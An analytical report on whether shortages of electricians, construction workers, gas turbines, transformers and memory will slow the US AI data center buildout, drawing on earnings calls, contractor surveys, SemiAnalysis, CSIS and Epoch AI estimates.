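# Will shortages of electricians, construction labor and equipment constrain AI data center buildout?

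## What an AI data center needs, and how opinion on the scarce input has moved

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The computers carry specialized chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, and turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. Most of the equipment around them brings power in or carries heat out, so the industry usually measures a data center in watts rather than floor area. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that a 300 MW campus uses as much electricity as about 200,000 American homes.

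The largest builders are the hyperscalers, companies that run data centers at very large scale. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, and their planned spending for the full year at $720 billion to $740 billion. The dispute is over whether there are enough workers, machines and electricity to get the data centers they are paying for running on schedule.

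A data center's size in megawatts can refer to the computers alone (IT capacity) or to the whole site. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) consider a cluster of 20,480 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each GPU, with its share of processors, networking and storage, needs 1,389 watts, so the cluster needs 28.4 MW of IT capacity. If cooling, lighting and wiring losses add a quarter, the whole site needs about 35.5 MW at full load.

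### From empty land to running chips

A developer starts with land, permits and an application for electricity. Developers apply early because interconnection, the process by which a grid operator studies, approves and builds a new connection, often takes longer than constructing the building. The table gives rough times for one large building. The stages overlap, and when power arrives on time, it commonly takes a year and a half to two years to get from breaking ground to the first working computers.

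| Stage | Who does the work | Rough time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land, permits, application for power | Developers, engineers, lawyers, local officials | Several months to more than two years |
| Ground works and building shell | Machine operators, concrete crews, ironworkers, roofers | 6 to 12 months |
| Electrical and cooling systems | Electricians, pipefitters, sheet-metal workers | 6 to 12 months, partly alongside the shell |
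| Power line and substation, or a power plant on site | Lineworkers and electricians; for a plant also pipefitters, millwrights and boilermakers | One year to five or more, in parallel with the rest |
| Testing | Commissioning engineers, electricians, controls technicians | 2 to 6 months |
| Chips | Server technicians and network cablers | Weeks to a few months |

Installing the electrical and cooling systems takes the most skilled labor, and it depends on equipment that the developer must order long before the rooms for it are built. During testing, engineers load the system with heaters that stand in for computers, then cut the utility supply to see whether the batteries and generators take over.

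The chips go in last and cost the most. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors in October 2026 that about 65% of its quarterly spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers, according to Fitzgerald. The servers have a useful life of about six years, so if a crew finishes the wiring three months late, equipment worth more than the building sits idle for part of that life. The owner has good reason to pay a great deal to avoid such a delay.

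### The path of the electricity

For a given amount of power, raising the voltage lowers the current, and the loss in a wire grows with the square of the current. Ten times the voltage gives a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Power therefore travels at high voltage for as long as possible, and the voltage is stepped down close to the computers.

Ontiveros and colleagues describe how power reaches the computers in a data center. A large campus draws its power from a transmission line at 138,000 volts or more, which lineworkers string to a substation on the site. There, high-voltage transformers lower the voltage to between 11,000 and 33,000 volts. A campus with a peak load of 150 MW might use two of these transformers, or three to have a backup if one fails. The power then passes through switchgear, steel cabinets of breakers and switches that route it and cut off any branch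 with a fault. Electricians run cable from the switchgear to smaller transformers beside each data hall, the room that holds the computers. These transformers lower the voltage to 415 volts, and more switchgear splits the supply between the cooling equipment and the computers. The computers' share reaches the racks through an uninterruptible power supply, which is a bank of batteries with control electronics.

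Each of the smaller transformers has a backup generator beside it, usually diesel, which takes about a minute to start. The batteries respond within ten milliseconds and last five to ten minutes.

Ontiveros and colleagues believe that each building at one Microsoft site has 48 MW of IT capacity in five data halls, with four generators and four transformers per hall, or twenty of each per building. A campus built the same way with 1 GW of IT capacity would have 21 buildings, with more than 400 generators and 400 transformers that people have to make, deliver, connect and test. Newer designs fit more power capacity into each building, but the amount of electrical equipment still rises roughly with capacity.

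A developer that cannot wait for the grid can generate power on site with gas turbines or reciprocating engines (piston engines that drive generators). This behind-the-meter power avoids the wait for a transmission line, but the site still needs switchgear, transformers by the data halls and electricians. It also adds a power plant that needs its own skilled tradespeople, so on-site generation makes the shortages of equipment and labor somewhat worse.

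### What "constrain" can mean

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the pace of the buildout. If in some year there are chips for 12 GW, finished buildings for 10 GW and electricity for 9 GW, the industry can switch on 9 GW. Another gigawatt of electricity would raise the total to 10, but more chips or buildings would add nothing, even if buyers also found them scarce.

People who say that a shortage will "constrain" AI data centers may mean that it will raise costs, delay particular projects, or slow the growth of total computing power. Costs and delays can both increase without slowing that growth.

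Suppose developers plan ten campuses of 1 GW each for 2027, but chipmakers can supply chips for only eight. A shortage of electricians raises their pay by 30% and delays two campuses until 2028. The owners of those two lose customers, and the trade press reports a labor crisis. But the other eight campuses use all the available chips, so the world gains 8 GW of computing in 2027, the same as it would have without the shortage. Labor slows the growth of computing power only if more than two campuses are delayed. If four are, for example, only 6 GW opens and chips for 2 GW sit in warehouses.

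The extra cost need not be large either. If electricians' pay is a tenth (a figure chosen for illustration) of the cost of a data center without its computers, and data centers are 35% of total spending, as at Alphabet, a 30% raise for electricians adds about 1% to that total. So reports of rising wages and late projects, which make up much of the evidence in this debate, are not enough to show whether AI computing will grow more slowly.

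### Four positions

Contractors and building unions tend to think the supply of skilled workers is what limits construction. An apprentice takes four or five years to become an electrician, and high wages in one state mostly draw workers from sites in another.

Utilities and equipment makers say the scarce inputs are hardware and power. Manufacturers have sold turbines and large transformers far in advance, new factories take years to build, and a finished data center cannot run without electricity.

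Some analysts, including SemiAnalysis and the research group Epoch AI, have argued that buyers with enough money get around most physical shortages. They can pay for a place in the queue, accept less efficient machines, generate their own power or build somewhere else.

Others think that government decides how constrained the buildout is, through permits, grid rules, tariffs and immigration law. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a well-known supporter of this view. People who hold it usually draw a comparison with China.

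These positions conflict less than they seem to. A contractor who cannot staff a site in Texas is describing a delay to one project, while an analyst who expects spending to overcome the shortages is usually talking about the national total. The main disagreement is over how quickly high prices will increase total supply rather than just move existing supply from one buyer to another.

### How the named bottleneck moved

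In 2023, chips were the scarce input, and few people disputed it. That September, Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, said TSMC could meet only about 80% of customers' needs. The shortage was in packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and he expected it to ease in about a year and a half.

In March 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* that data centers had replaced chips as the limit on the buildout. Using a database of more than 3,500 North American data centers and a forecast of chip shipments, they expected worldwide demand for IT capacity to rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW by 2026, with AI responsible for 90% of the growth. They also expected that US capacity would need to triple between 2023 and 2027. Even the consensus forecast of Nvidia's 2024 sales, which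 they thought was wrong, implied more than 4.2 GW of new demand, nearly a tenth of the data center capacity that existed at the time.

Much of the existing space was also unsuited to AI. Most data centers for rent could supply about 12 kilowatts to a rack, enough for only one server with eight H100s, which needs more than 10. Refitting these buildings meant finding room for more generators, transformers and cooling pipes. Meta halted some planned projects to redesign them for AI.

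The same article discussed Elon Musk's forecast, made at a conference in early 2024, that transformers would run short next and electricity after that, perhaps as soon as 2025. Patel and colleagues thought he was mostly right about the physical limits but rejected his claim that AI computing was growing tenfold every six months. They estimated growth of 50% to 60% a quarter, or somewhat more than a doubling every six months.

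Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also named electricity. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the GPU shortage was easing and that companies would run into energy limits before further investment stopped being worthwhile. He said Meta would probably build larger clusters if it could get the power. He put much of the blame on slow permitting for power plants and transmission lines, so his remarks support people who emphasize government constraints as well as those who emphasize power.

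The best-known statement of the problem came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in a podcast interview in the autumn of 2025. He said his problem was no longer the supply of chips but a lack of "warm shells" to plug them into, and that chips could end up sitting in inventory. Ontiveros and colleagues use "warm shell" to mean a leased building with its utility connection ready, in which the tenant still has to install the electrical and cooling systems. Nadella seems to have used the term more loosely, for any building ready to take chips. A warm shell in the stricter sense still needs months of electricians' work before it can take them.

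Based on the example above, we would expect chips to wait for buildings if buildings were the binding constraint, as they did at Microsoft at that moment. Microsoft was still growing very fast. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reported that on the company's earnings call that October, Nadella announced plans to raise total AI capacity by more than 80% within the year and roughly double the data center footprint in two years. The shortage kept Microsoft from growing even faster. Foley's (2025) *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* reported that the company's executives expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026.

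During 2026, people began to talk less about shortages of "power" and "data center space" and more about shortages of turbines, transformers, switchgear and the people who install them. This is partly a change of vocabulary, since a building that was late in 2024 may well have been waiting for switchgear or electricians. But it also reflects a real change, because chip output had risen and developers had taken many of the sites where a grid connection was easy to get.

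### The earnings calls of October 2026

The shortage continued past June 2026. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts on October 28 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, against its own forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood attributed the lower spending partly to late deliveries of computing capacity that other companies supply to Microsoft. The cause could have been a late building, grid connection or shipment of servers, so her explanation is weak evidence for any one bottleneck.

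The delay also did little to slow Microsoft's growth. Microsoft cut its spending plan for calendar 2026 by about 3%, from $175 billion to $170 billion, and revenue from Azure, its cloud business, rose 48% from a year earlier.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). By late October, customers had booked the capacity of Amazon's cloud business for the rest of the year and most of the next (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*). On the October call, Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, which would fill about 3 GW of IT capacity annually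 if each needed as much power as an H100. Amazon's actual mix of chips will differ, but if it is adding capacity on anything like this scale, shortages of electricians or transformers have not stopped its buildout.

Memory had become scarce again. In July Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion, to $220 billion, because of higher prices for memory and other components. In October Microsoft said that about three quarters of its quarterly spending had gone on short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs, and that the sum included higher memory and storage costs (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The chipmaker Intel said that shortages of packaging, memory and other components had held back its shipments (EconoTimes, 2026, *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits*). TSMC had also had trouble with packaging, in 2023.

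The memory shortage has mainly raised Amazon's costs so far, but it may limit how much the industry as a whole can build. When memory factories are already running at full capacity, a buyer who pays more gets chips that would have gone to someone else, and the total supply doesn't grow until the factories expand. Higher prices also mean that the 84% rise in the four companies' spending overstates the growth in the computers they bought.

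Alphabet has dealt with scarcity by buying far ahead. According to Fitzgerald, it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, under agreements that secure technical infrastructure, inventory, leases and energy over several years. Commitments of that size give suppliers a reason to build factories, but the four companies have less spare cash to fund them. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Jassy told investors that Amazon could fund its plan and would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

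## Whether there will be enough electricians and other skilled workers

Contractors and unions base much of their argument on how long an apprenticeship takes. Someone who starts in 2026 will not qualify until about 2030.

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main US electricians' union, estimates that electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data center, as Fore reported in *A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat* (2026). Nearly 30% of union electricians are between 50 and 70 years old, and the trade expects to lose about 20,000 people a year to retirement.

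Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has also called the lack of electricians the biggest problem slowing the company's US data center expansion. Microsoft does not benefit from higher pay for electricians, so his ranking is better evidence than the union's, although the company would gain if public money trained more electricians.

The IBEW's cost figure probably includes more than labor. The Texas Tribune describes it as the share of the budget that goes to electrical subcontractors, whose bills usually cover cable and equipment as well as wages. Electricians work 30% to 40% of the hours on a data center project, according to *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, a SemiAnalysis article by Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026).

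### What the surveys asked

Most of the survey evidence comes from the *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* by the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade association. AGC and the training body NCCER surveyed construction firms in July and August 2026, and 1,830 people answered at least part of the questionnaire. Among firms with openings for electricians, 81% reported difficulty filling them, the highest share for any trade. But 76% of firms looking for concrete workers also reported difficulty, so much of the reported difficulty is not specific to electricians.

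AGC also asked firms what had delayed their projects. The most common cause was a shortage of workers, either their own or their subcontractors', which 42% of firms reported, down from 45% a year earlier. Electrical equipment was next, at 29%. These percentages cover delays on any kind of project and don't measure how long the delays were. Only 28% of respondents had worked on a data center in the past year.

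The press has widely quoted another result, that 58% of firms see more competition for skilled workers because of data centers. This is probably not 58% of all contractors, because AGC describes the firms on which the percentage is based as those "reporting on those effects" in one place and as contractors doing data center work in another. Local results are based on even fewer firms. In Georgia, the busiest state for data center construction at the end of June, only about six firms responded, according to Hansen's *Data centers dominate Georgia construction, creating new labor pressures* (2026).

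AGC's previous survey, from late 2025, had 951 responses. In it, 82% of firms reported trouble filling hourly craft jobs, the highest share in three years, according to Glass Magazine. The staffing company Kelly Services also found an acute shortage of data center workers (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). Kelly makes its money by finding workers for employers, and AGC lobbies for training funds and construction visas, so both have reasons to emphasize scarcity.

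### Four figures that count different things

Articles about data centers often quote figures that cover a much larger workforce. *The Labor Reality Behind Today’s Data Center Construction Boom* (2026), from another staffing firm, HireQuest, gives a shortage of about 439,000 workers in data center construction "specifically". That is the number the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC) had published for all US construction in 2025.

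| Figure | What it counts | How its author derived it | Who produced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 349,000 in 2026 | New workers needed in all US construction | Forecast spending, converted into jobs, with an allowance for retirements | ABC, whose members employ construction workers |
| 81,000 a year | Job openings for electricians of every kind | Projected growth plus replacements | Bureau of Labor Statistics, a federal agency with no stake in the dispute |
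| 63,000 to 140,000 by 2030 | Extra skilled workers for AI data centers and their power supply | Worker-years per megawatt, in three scenarios | CSIS, a think tank that proposes a national training consortium |
| 288,000 in 2027 | Shortfall of data center construction workers, all trades | Hours of work in each state, set against the workers within reach | SemiAnalysis, which sells the underlying model |

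In ABC's model, each extra $1 billion of construction spending creates about 3,450 jobs, but most of the need for new workers in 2026 comes from retirements, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). ABC expects that need to rise to 456,000 workers in 2027. Its estimates had earlier fallen from more than half a million in both 2023 and 2024, according to Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*. Because they fell while data center construction was booming, they are a poor guide to whether data centers can find workers.

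Most of the 81,000 openings for electricians that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects each year are to replace workers who leave the occupation. Federal projections in O*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends* show the number of US electricians growing from 818,700 in 2024 to 896,100 in 2034. That is about 7,700 new jobs a year, or about a tenth of the openings.

The CSIS range is specific to AI. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* assumes 5 worker-years for each megawatt of data center, 6 for each megawatt of power generation and a small amount for transmission. Its low scenario follows the pattern of the dot-com boom and bust, and its high scenario follows the spread of electricity and steel after 1870. The high scenario includes 50 GW of new generation by 2030. Building 50 GW of data centers and 50 GW of generation at those rates takes 550,000 worker-years, or 110,000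 workers for five years, so the high estimate of 140,000 is at least consistent with the paper's assumptions. The high scenario may now be too low, because SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generation at AI data centers alone, though some of that equipment will arrive after 2030.

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives SemiAnalysis's own estimate of the labor gap. The firm converts its forecast of construction in each state into hours for every trade, then subtracts the labor available to that state, allowing for workers drawn away by other states. The calculation assumes that a gigawatt will keep needing about as much labor as it does now, with no savings from modular construction. On the same assumption, Bontigui and colleagues expect a shortage of electricians to emerge in 2027, worst in states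 such as Texas and Ohio, so even this model doesn't show a national shortage of electricians in 2026.

### Abilene

The best-documented local case is Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe is building a campus for Oracle and OpenAI. Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract workers, and the site needed more than 9,000 of them at its peak, according to Bontigui and colleagues.

Gene Lantrip, a local home builder, told The Texas Tribune in April 2026 that his houses were taking two months longer to finish than before the data centers came. His electrical subcontractor had lost two lead workers and several helpers. Scotty Wristen, who owns a small electrical firm in the city, had lost five workers. He could pay $20 an hour, while the data center paid $35 plus overtime and a daily allowance.

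By late November, Wristen had told CNBC that data centers paid at least triple what he could and that another local firm had lost 42 workers in one day, according to Voltgrid News. His two pay comparisons may both be right. A worker who does 60 hours a week at $35 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, earns $2,450, about three times the $800 earned for 40 hours at $20. Overtime is probably much of what attracts workers to these sites.

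These accounts show that data centers are delaying houses, but not that a shortage of electricians is delaying data centers. The CNBC report did not identify a data center project delayed by a stated number of months. Bloomberg reported that labor shortages had helped push some of Oracle's completion dates for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, but Oracle denied it.

The national evidence also looks more like crowding out. In AGC's 2026 survey, 37% of firms had cut their workforce by at least 5% over the year, slightly more than the share that had expanded by that much. But among firms with over $500 million in revenue, 79% had expanded. More than half of all respondents had seen a project other than a data center canceled, postponed or scaled back, most often because of rising costs. Some of the workers on those projects were presumably free to move to other projects.

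Building costs rose more than 7% in a year in Dallas, Pittsburgh and Baltimore, compared with 3.9% nationally, according to Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026). National construction wages grew 4.3% over the year to the end of 2025, compared with 3.3% across the private sector (Construction Citizen). The gap would probably be wider than one percentage point if the whole industry had run out of workers, though the market for electricians could be much tighter than the average for all trades.

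Data centers can draw workers from other construction projects only up to a point, because each project they displace leaves fewer workers to attract. Nationally, they don't yet seem close to that point. Oxford Economics expects data centers to make up only 4.5% of US construction activity in 2030, although they need more electricians for their size than most buildings do.

### Pay, travel and training

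A data center owner can outbid almost any other employer for skilled workers. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that installing the electrical and cooling systems takes about 12,000 hours of site labor per megawatt, and that an electrician on site costs about $63 an hour with overtime and site premiums. At that rate, the labor costs $756,000 per megawatt, or 5% of the $14.6 million per megawatt they estimate for a conventional data center without its computers. They estimate that idle GPUs cost $500,000 per megawatt per month. An owner would therefore save money by doubling the whole crew's pay if that avoided a delay of more than six or seven weeks.

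Scarce labor may raise costs by more than the increase in wages. The developer QTS estimates that pressure on labor has raised construction costs by 20% to 30% per megawatt, more than wages alone could easily explain. The increase may also include larger margins for subcontractors and slower work by inexperienced crews.

Higher pay brings in workers from other places. Microsoft employs electricians who commute from 75 miles away or relocate for a job, according to Fore. Allwork.Space's *AI’s Breakneck Buildout Triggers Data Center Workforce Arms Race* (2025) describes temporary housing camps, crews arriving by plane and sites working around the clock. Moving workers doesn't increase the total supply of labor, but overtime does. An electrician who goes from 40 to 60 hours a week can do up to 50% more work, depending on how much fatigue reduces their output.

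Higher pay may also keep people in the trade. About 73,000 of the 81,000 yearly openings for electricians replace people who leave. If the union's figure is right, only about 20,000 of those people are retiring. Most of the others move to different occupations. If a fifth of them stayed for better pay, the country would have over 10,000 more electricians each year without training more people. Some of those who change occupation become supervisors, though, and still work in construction.

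Training is slower, and the main obstacle is now a shortage of apprenticeship places rather than recruits. Fore reports that applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of places. CSIS blames the shortage of places on a lack of instructors. An electrician with data center experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 in the field, while teaching posts often pay $50,000 to $70,000.

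Technology companies have started to fund training. Google pledged $15 million to a partnership with the Electrical Training Alliance, and Meta has put $115 million into an academy it runs with ABC. Meta's contribution is less than 0.25% of the cost of its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, so the company could spend much more if it thought training would help in time.

IBEW Local 26, which covers the Washington area, including the huge cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, has doubled its membership since 2018, to more than 14,700. That is about 9% a year, which is fast for a trade with long apprenticeships but much slower than the growth in data center spending. Unions also have reason to be careful about expanding, because nearly a quarter of the IBEW's construction members were out of work during the 2008 recession, and a data center needs few electricians once it opens.

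### Moving the work into factories

SemiAnalysis considers most data center bottlenecks solvable but treats trade labor as an exception. Bontigui and colleagues write that "you cannot quickly solve for a shortage of electricians and pipefitters." This exception is some evidence that labor is a harder constraint than most, although the firm also sells research on the companies that would profit from a labor shortage. It sees developers responding by using fewer workers on site.

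In modular construction, a factory assembles a complete unit, such as an electrical room with its switchgear, batteries and wiring, while other crews prepare the ground. A truck delivers the unit, a crane sets it in place, and a smaller crew connects it. Amazon has redesigned its standard data hall so that much of the interior arrives this way, on steel frames about 45 feet long. This cuts installation time from up to 15 weeks to two or three, and can save more than 50,000 hours of electricians' work on site for each module.

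In Bontigui and colleagues' model of a 50 MW data hall, moving the electrical and mechanical work into a factory cuts site labor by 63%, from 12,000 hours per megawatt to 4,500, and hours for licensed electricians by 85%. The table applies these figures to 1 GW of IT capacity, assuming a worker-year of 2,000 hours and that electricians do 40% of the conventional work, the top of SemiAnalysis's range for a whole project. Their share of the work modeled here is probably higher, because a whole project also includes the ground works and shell, where electricians do little.

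| Installing electrical and cooling systems for 1 GW | Conventional | Modular |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site hours | 12 million | 4.5 million |
| Worker-years on site | 6,000 | 2,250 |
| Of which licensed electricians | 2,400 | 360 |

If the industry built 10 GW of data centers a year with conventional construction, it would need 24,000 electricians, about 3% of those in the country. If 3 GW were in Texas, the state would need 7,200, about 10% of the 71,000 who work there. Modular construction would cut the Texas figure to about 1,080. A shortage can therefore be severe in one state even when the country has enough electricians, and modular construction helps most where building is concentrated.

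The same calculation gives reason to doubt the estimate that 288,000 workers will be missing in 2027. At 6,000 worker-years per gigawatt, that many people could install the systems for 48 GW in a year, half of the IT capacity that SemiAnalysis had expected the world to need by 2026. Ground works, shells and campuses due to open later also require workers, but that extra demand would have to be very large to leave a shortfall of 288,000.

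Other estimates of labor needs are much lower. CSIS assumes 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, or 900 worker-years per gigawatt. This probably undercounts electricians, because CSIS took its mix of trades from federal data on building contractors, and most electricians work for specialist subcontractors. Chmura, a labor-data company, cites a study that found peak crews of 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt, compared with about 300 workers, or 6 per megawatt, in SemiAnalysis's model hall.

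Modular construction can ease the shortage of electricians even if only some data centers use it. A shortage is the gap between demand and supply, so a small percentage cut in demand can close a large part of it. If developers need 100 electricians and can find 80, a 20% saving in labor eliminates the shortage. Bontigui and colleagues expect modular designs to account for more than 30% of operating capacity by the end of 2028, though many of these sites will use factory-built units for only part of the work.

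### Work that modular construction cannot remove

Factories that build modular systems need workers too. Average pay is almost the same, at $33 an hour in a factory and $34 on a construction site, and most of the saving from factory work comes from getting more done per hour. Factories can also train assemblers faster than the trades can train licensed electricians, and can operate where there is less competition for labor. But factories also have backlogs, and Vertiv, one of the largest suppliers, takes more than 12 months to deliver its modular systems.

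Testing a completed data center takes three to eight months, and most of it has to happen on site because the grid connection, generators and batteries are first connected to each other there. At a large site, the slowest part is often checking that every power unit, control panel and sensor is wired correctly and reports correctly to the building's control system. Some developers keep their schedules very short by cutting back on these tests, so faults appear after the computers are running.

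There are also doubts about quality. Suppliers expect more than 95% of inspection points in a factory to pass the first time, against 60% to 70% on site. Some operators and contractors told SemiAnalysis that the units had fallen short of this and had reliability problems. Repairing a module on site can use up all the time it saved. SemiAnalysis's estimate that modular construction shortens the building schedule by 36% comes from a model, and it is not yet clear how many real projects will match it.

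The labor needed to build an on-site power plant depends on the plant's type. A large combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, needs about half a construction worker per megawatt at its peak, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The 1,875 MW Guernsey plant in Ohio peaked at close to 1,000 workers. Even if a plant kept its peak crew for three years, it would use 1.5 worker-years per megawatt, far below the 6 that CSIS assumes for generation. Holbrook and colleagues also say that the power plant can account for a fifth to a quarter of the peak workforce on a 1 GW campus. A 1 GW plant would need about 500 workers at its peak, so this share implies a total of only 2,000 to 2,500 on the campus. Those 500 workers would be about 6% of a crew the size of Abilene's.

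Workers are scarce in particular trades. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers to install the high-pressure parts of the steam system, and the United States has only 10,200 boilermakers. The plants also need millwrights to align the turbines and pipe welders whose work can pass X-ray inspection.

Installing reciprocating engines takes no boilermakers but many electricians and millwrights, so the power plant and its data center compete for workers. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 engines to power 1.4 GW of IT capacity. Fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it, do not require workers from the scarcest trades. Bloom Energy, which makes nearly all the fuel cells on order for AI data centers, trains its own staff to install and maintain them. However, nobody has yet built a fuel-cell plant of several gigawatts.

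## Whether money can get round shortages of turbines and transformers

Gas turbine makers have sold several years of output in advance. GE Vernova, one of three companies that together hold about 85% of the world market, had 83 GW of turbines on order or reserved at the end of 2025. By July 2026 the total was 116 GW, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). The total reached 122 GW at the end of September, and GE Vernova (2026) expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year.

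The table compares the order books that Jaffe (2026) reported in August with the production plans in Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025). The last column is the order book divided by planned yearly output.

| Maker | Order book, summer 2026 | Planned yearly output | Years of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | 20 GW by 2026, 24 GW by 2028 | About 5 to 6 |
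| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 22 GW until 2027, over 30 GW by 2028 | About 2 to 3 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy | 35 GW (large turbines only) | To double over two years, no figure in GW | Unknown |

GE Vernova may take longer to fill its orders than the table implies. It shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year. At that rate, its current orders would take ten years to fill, though one quarter may not be typical.

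Large transformers are also scarce. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold their main lines of equipment three to four years ahead. Expanding production takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

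The manufacturers could afford to build more factories, but they are giving much of their cash to shareholders. In October GE Vernova doubled its limit on share buybacks to $20 billion. Siemens Energy nearly doubled its free cash flow before tax, to €8.8 billion, and announced up to €9 billion of additional buybacks, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). A factory that opens in 2029 pays off only if orders last well into the 2030s, and the manufacturers seem wary of counting on that. Scarcity is also profitable for them. GE Vernova attributes part of the better margins on its order book to "favorable price."

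CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. In *Out of Thin Air*, an essay on Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball describes turbines and transformers as "badly supply constrained" and doubts that the shortages will fully end within a few years.

### Epoch AI's case against a power limit

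In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power shortages would delay data center construction by months rather than years. The chips in a leading data center cost about ten times as much as its power. If the price of power tripled, the combined cost of chips and power would rise by only about 18%, and companies willing to buy that many chips would probably pay the increase.

Epoch AI asked whether enough power could be available at any price. It assumed American AI data centers would need 100 GW by 2030, above its expected range of 30 to 80 GW. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone plan to build more than 200 GW of turbines by then.

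Those turbines will be sold worldwide, however. American customers provided 20% to 40% of the big makers' revenue. If they receive the same share of the turbines, they will get 40 to 80 GW. Grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at times of peak demand, which leaves 32 to 64 GW. Even if AI companies got all of it, it would meet at most about two thirds of the assumed demand, and utilities want the turbines too. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know how much of the supply will go to AI.

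Epoch AI expects other power sources to fill the gap. At 2024's rate of installation, the United States would add 200 GW of solar power in five years, which Epoch AI counts as 40 GW for data centers because the sun does not always shine. Data centers could also use less electricity when the grid is busiest. Utilities build for the hottest afternoons, so there is spare capacity most of the time. A study that Epoch AI cites found that the grid could take 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts spread over about 85 hours. This would need no new turbines, but nobody has tried it at close to that scale, and Epoch AI thinks the estimate may be too optimistic.

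The turbine queue has also grown since Epoch AI wrote, when GE Vernova's order book ran into 2028. A buyer who orders now faces a wait of about five years, and can keep the delay to months only by buying someone else's place in the queue or using a different machine.

### What a faster power plant is worth

Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the cost of a power plant for an off-grid data center with 1 GW of IT capacity at about $5 billion. They estimate that selling access to AI models from that data center can bring in $100 billion a year at a gross margin of at least 90%. The gross profit would be at least $90 billion a year, or $247 million a day, which would cover the cost of the plant in about 20 days. With a tenth of the revenue and the same margin, it would take nearly seven months.

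The $100 billion per gigawatt is too high to be an average and is better read as what a leading AI company might earn in a year from its most valuable capacity. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads. At $100 billion per gigawatt, annual revenue would be about $3 trillion, far more than customers spend on AI.

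A more cautious calculation uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that idle GPUs cost $500 million a month for 1 GW. At that rate, a $5 billion plant that prevented the delay would pay for itself in ten months. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the wait for a grid connection is now seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. On-site power is therefore worth buying even if a running gigawatt is worth a fifteenth of what Holbrook and colleagues suggest.

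As with memory chips, though, higher bids don't increase supply while the factories are full. AI companies as a group can get more power only by taking turbines from other industries, using other kinds of generating equipment or persuading manufacturers to expand.

### Engines, fuel cells and resold turbines

Data center developers have quickly turned to other machines for power. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. Many of them make reciprocating engines, in sizes from 0.5 MW to 20 MW. Anthropic and Meta have each signed a deal with Enchanted Rock for 300 to 500 MW, which requires 600 to 1,000 of its 0.5 MW engines.

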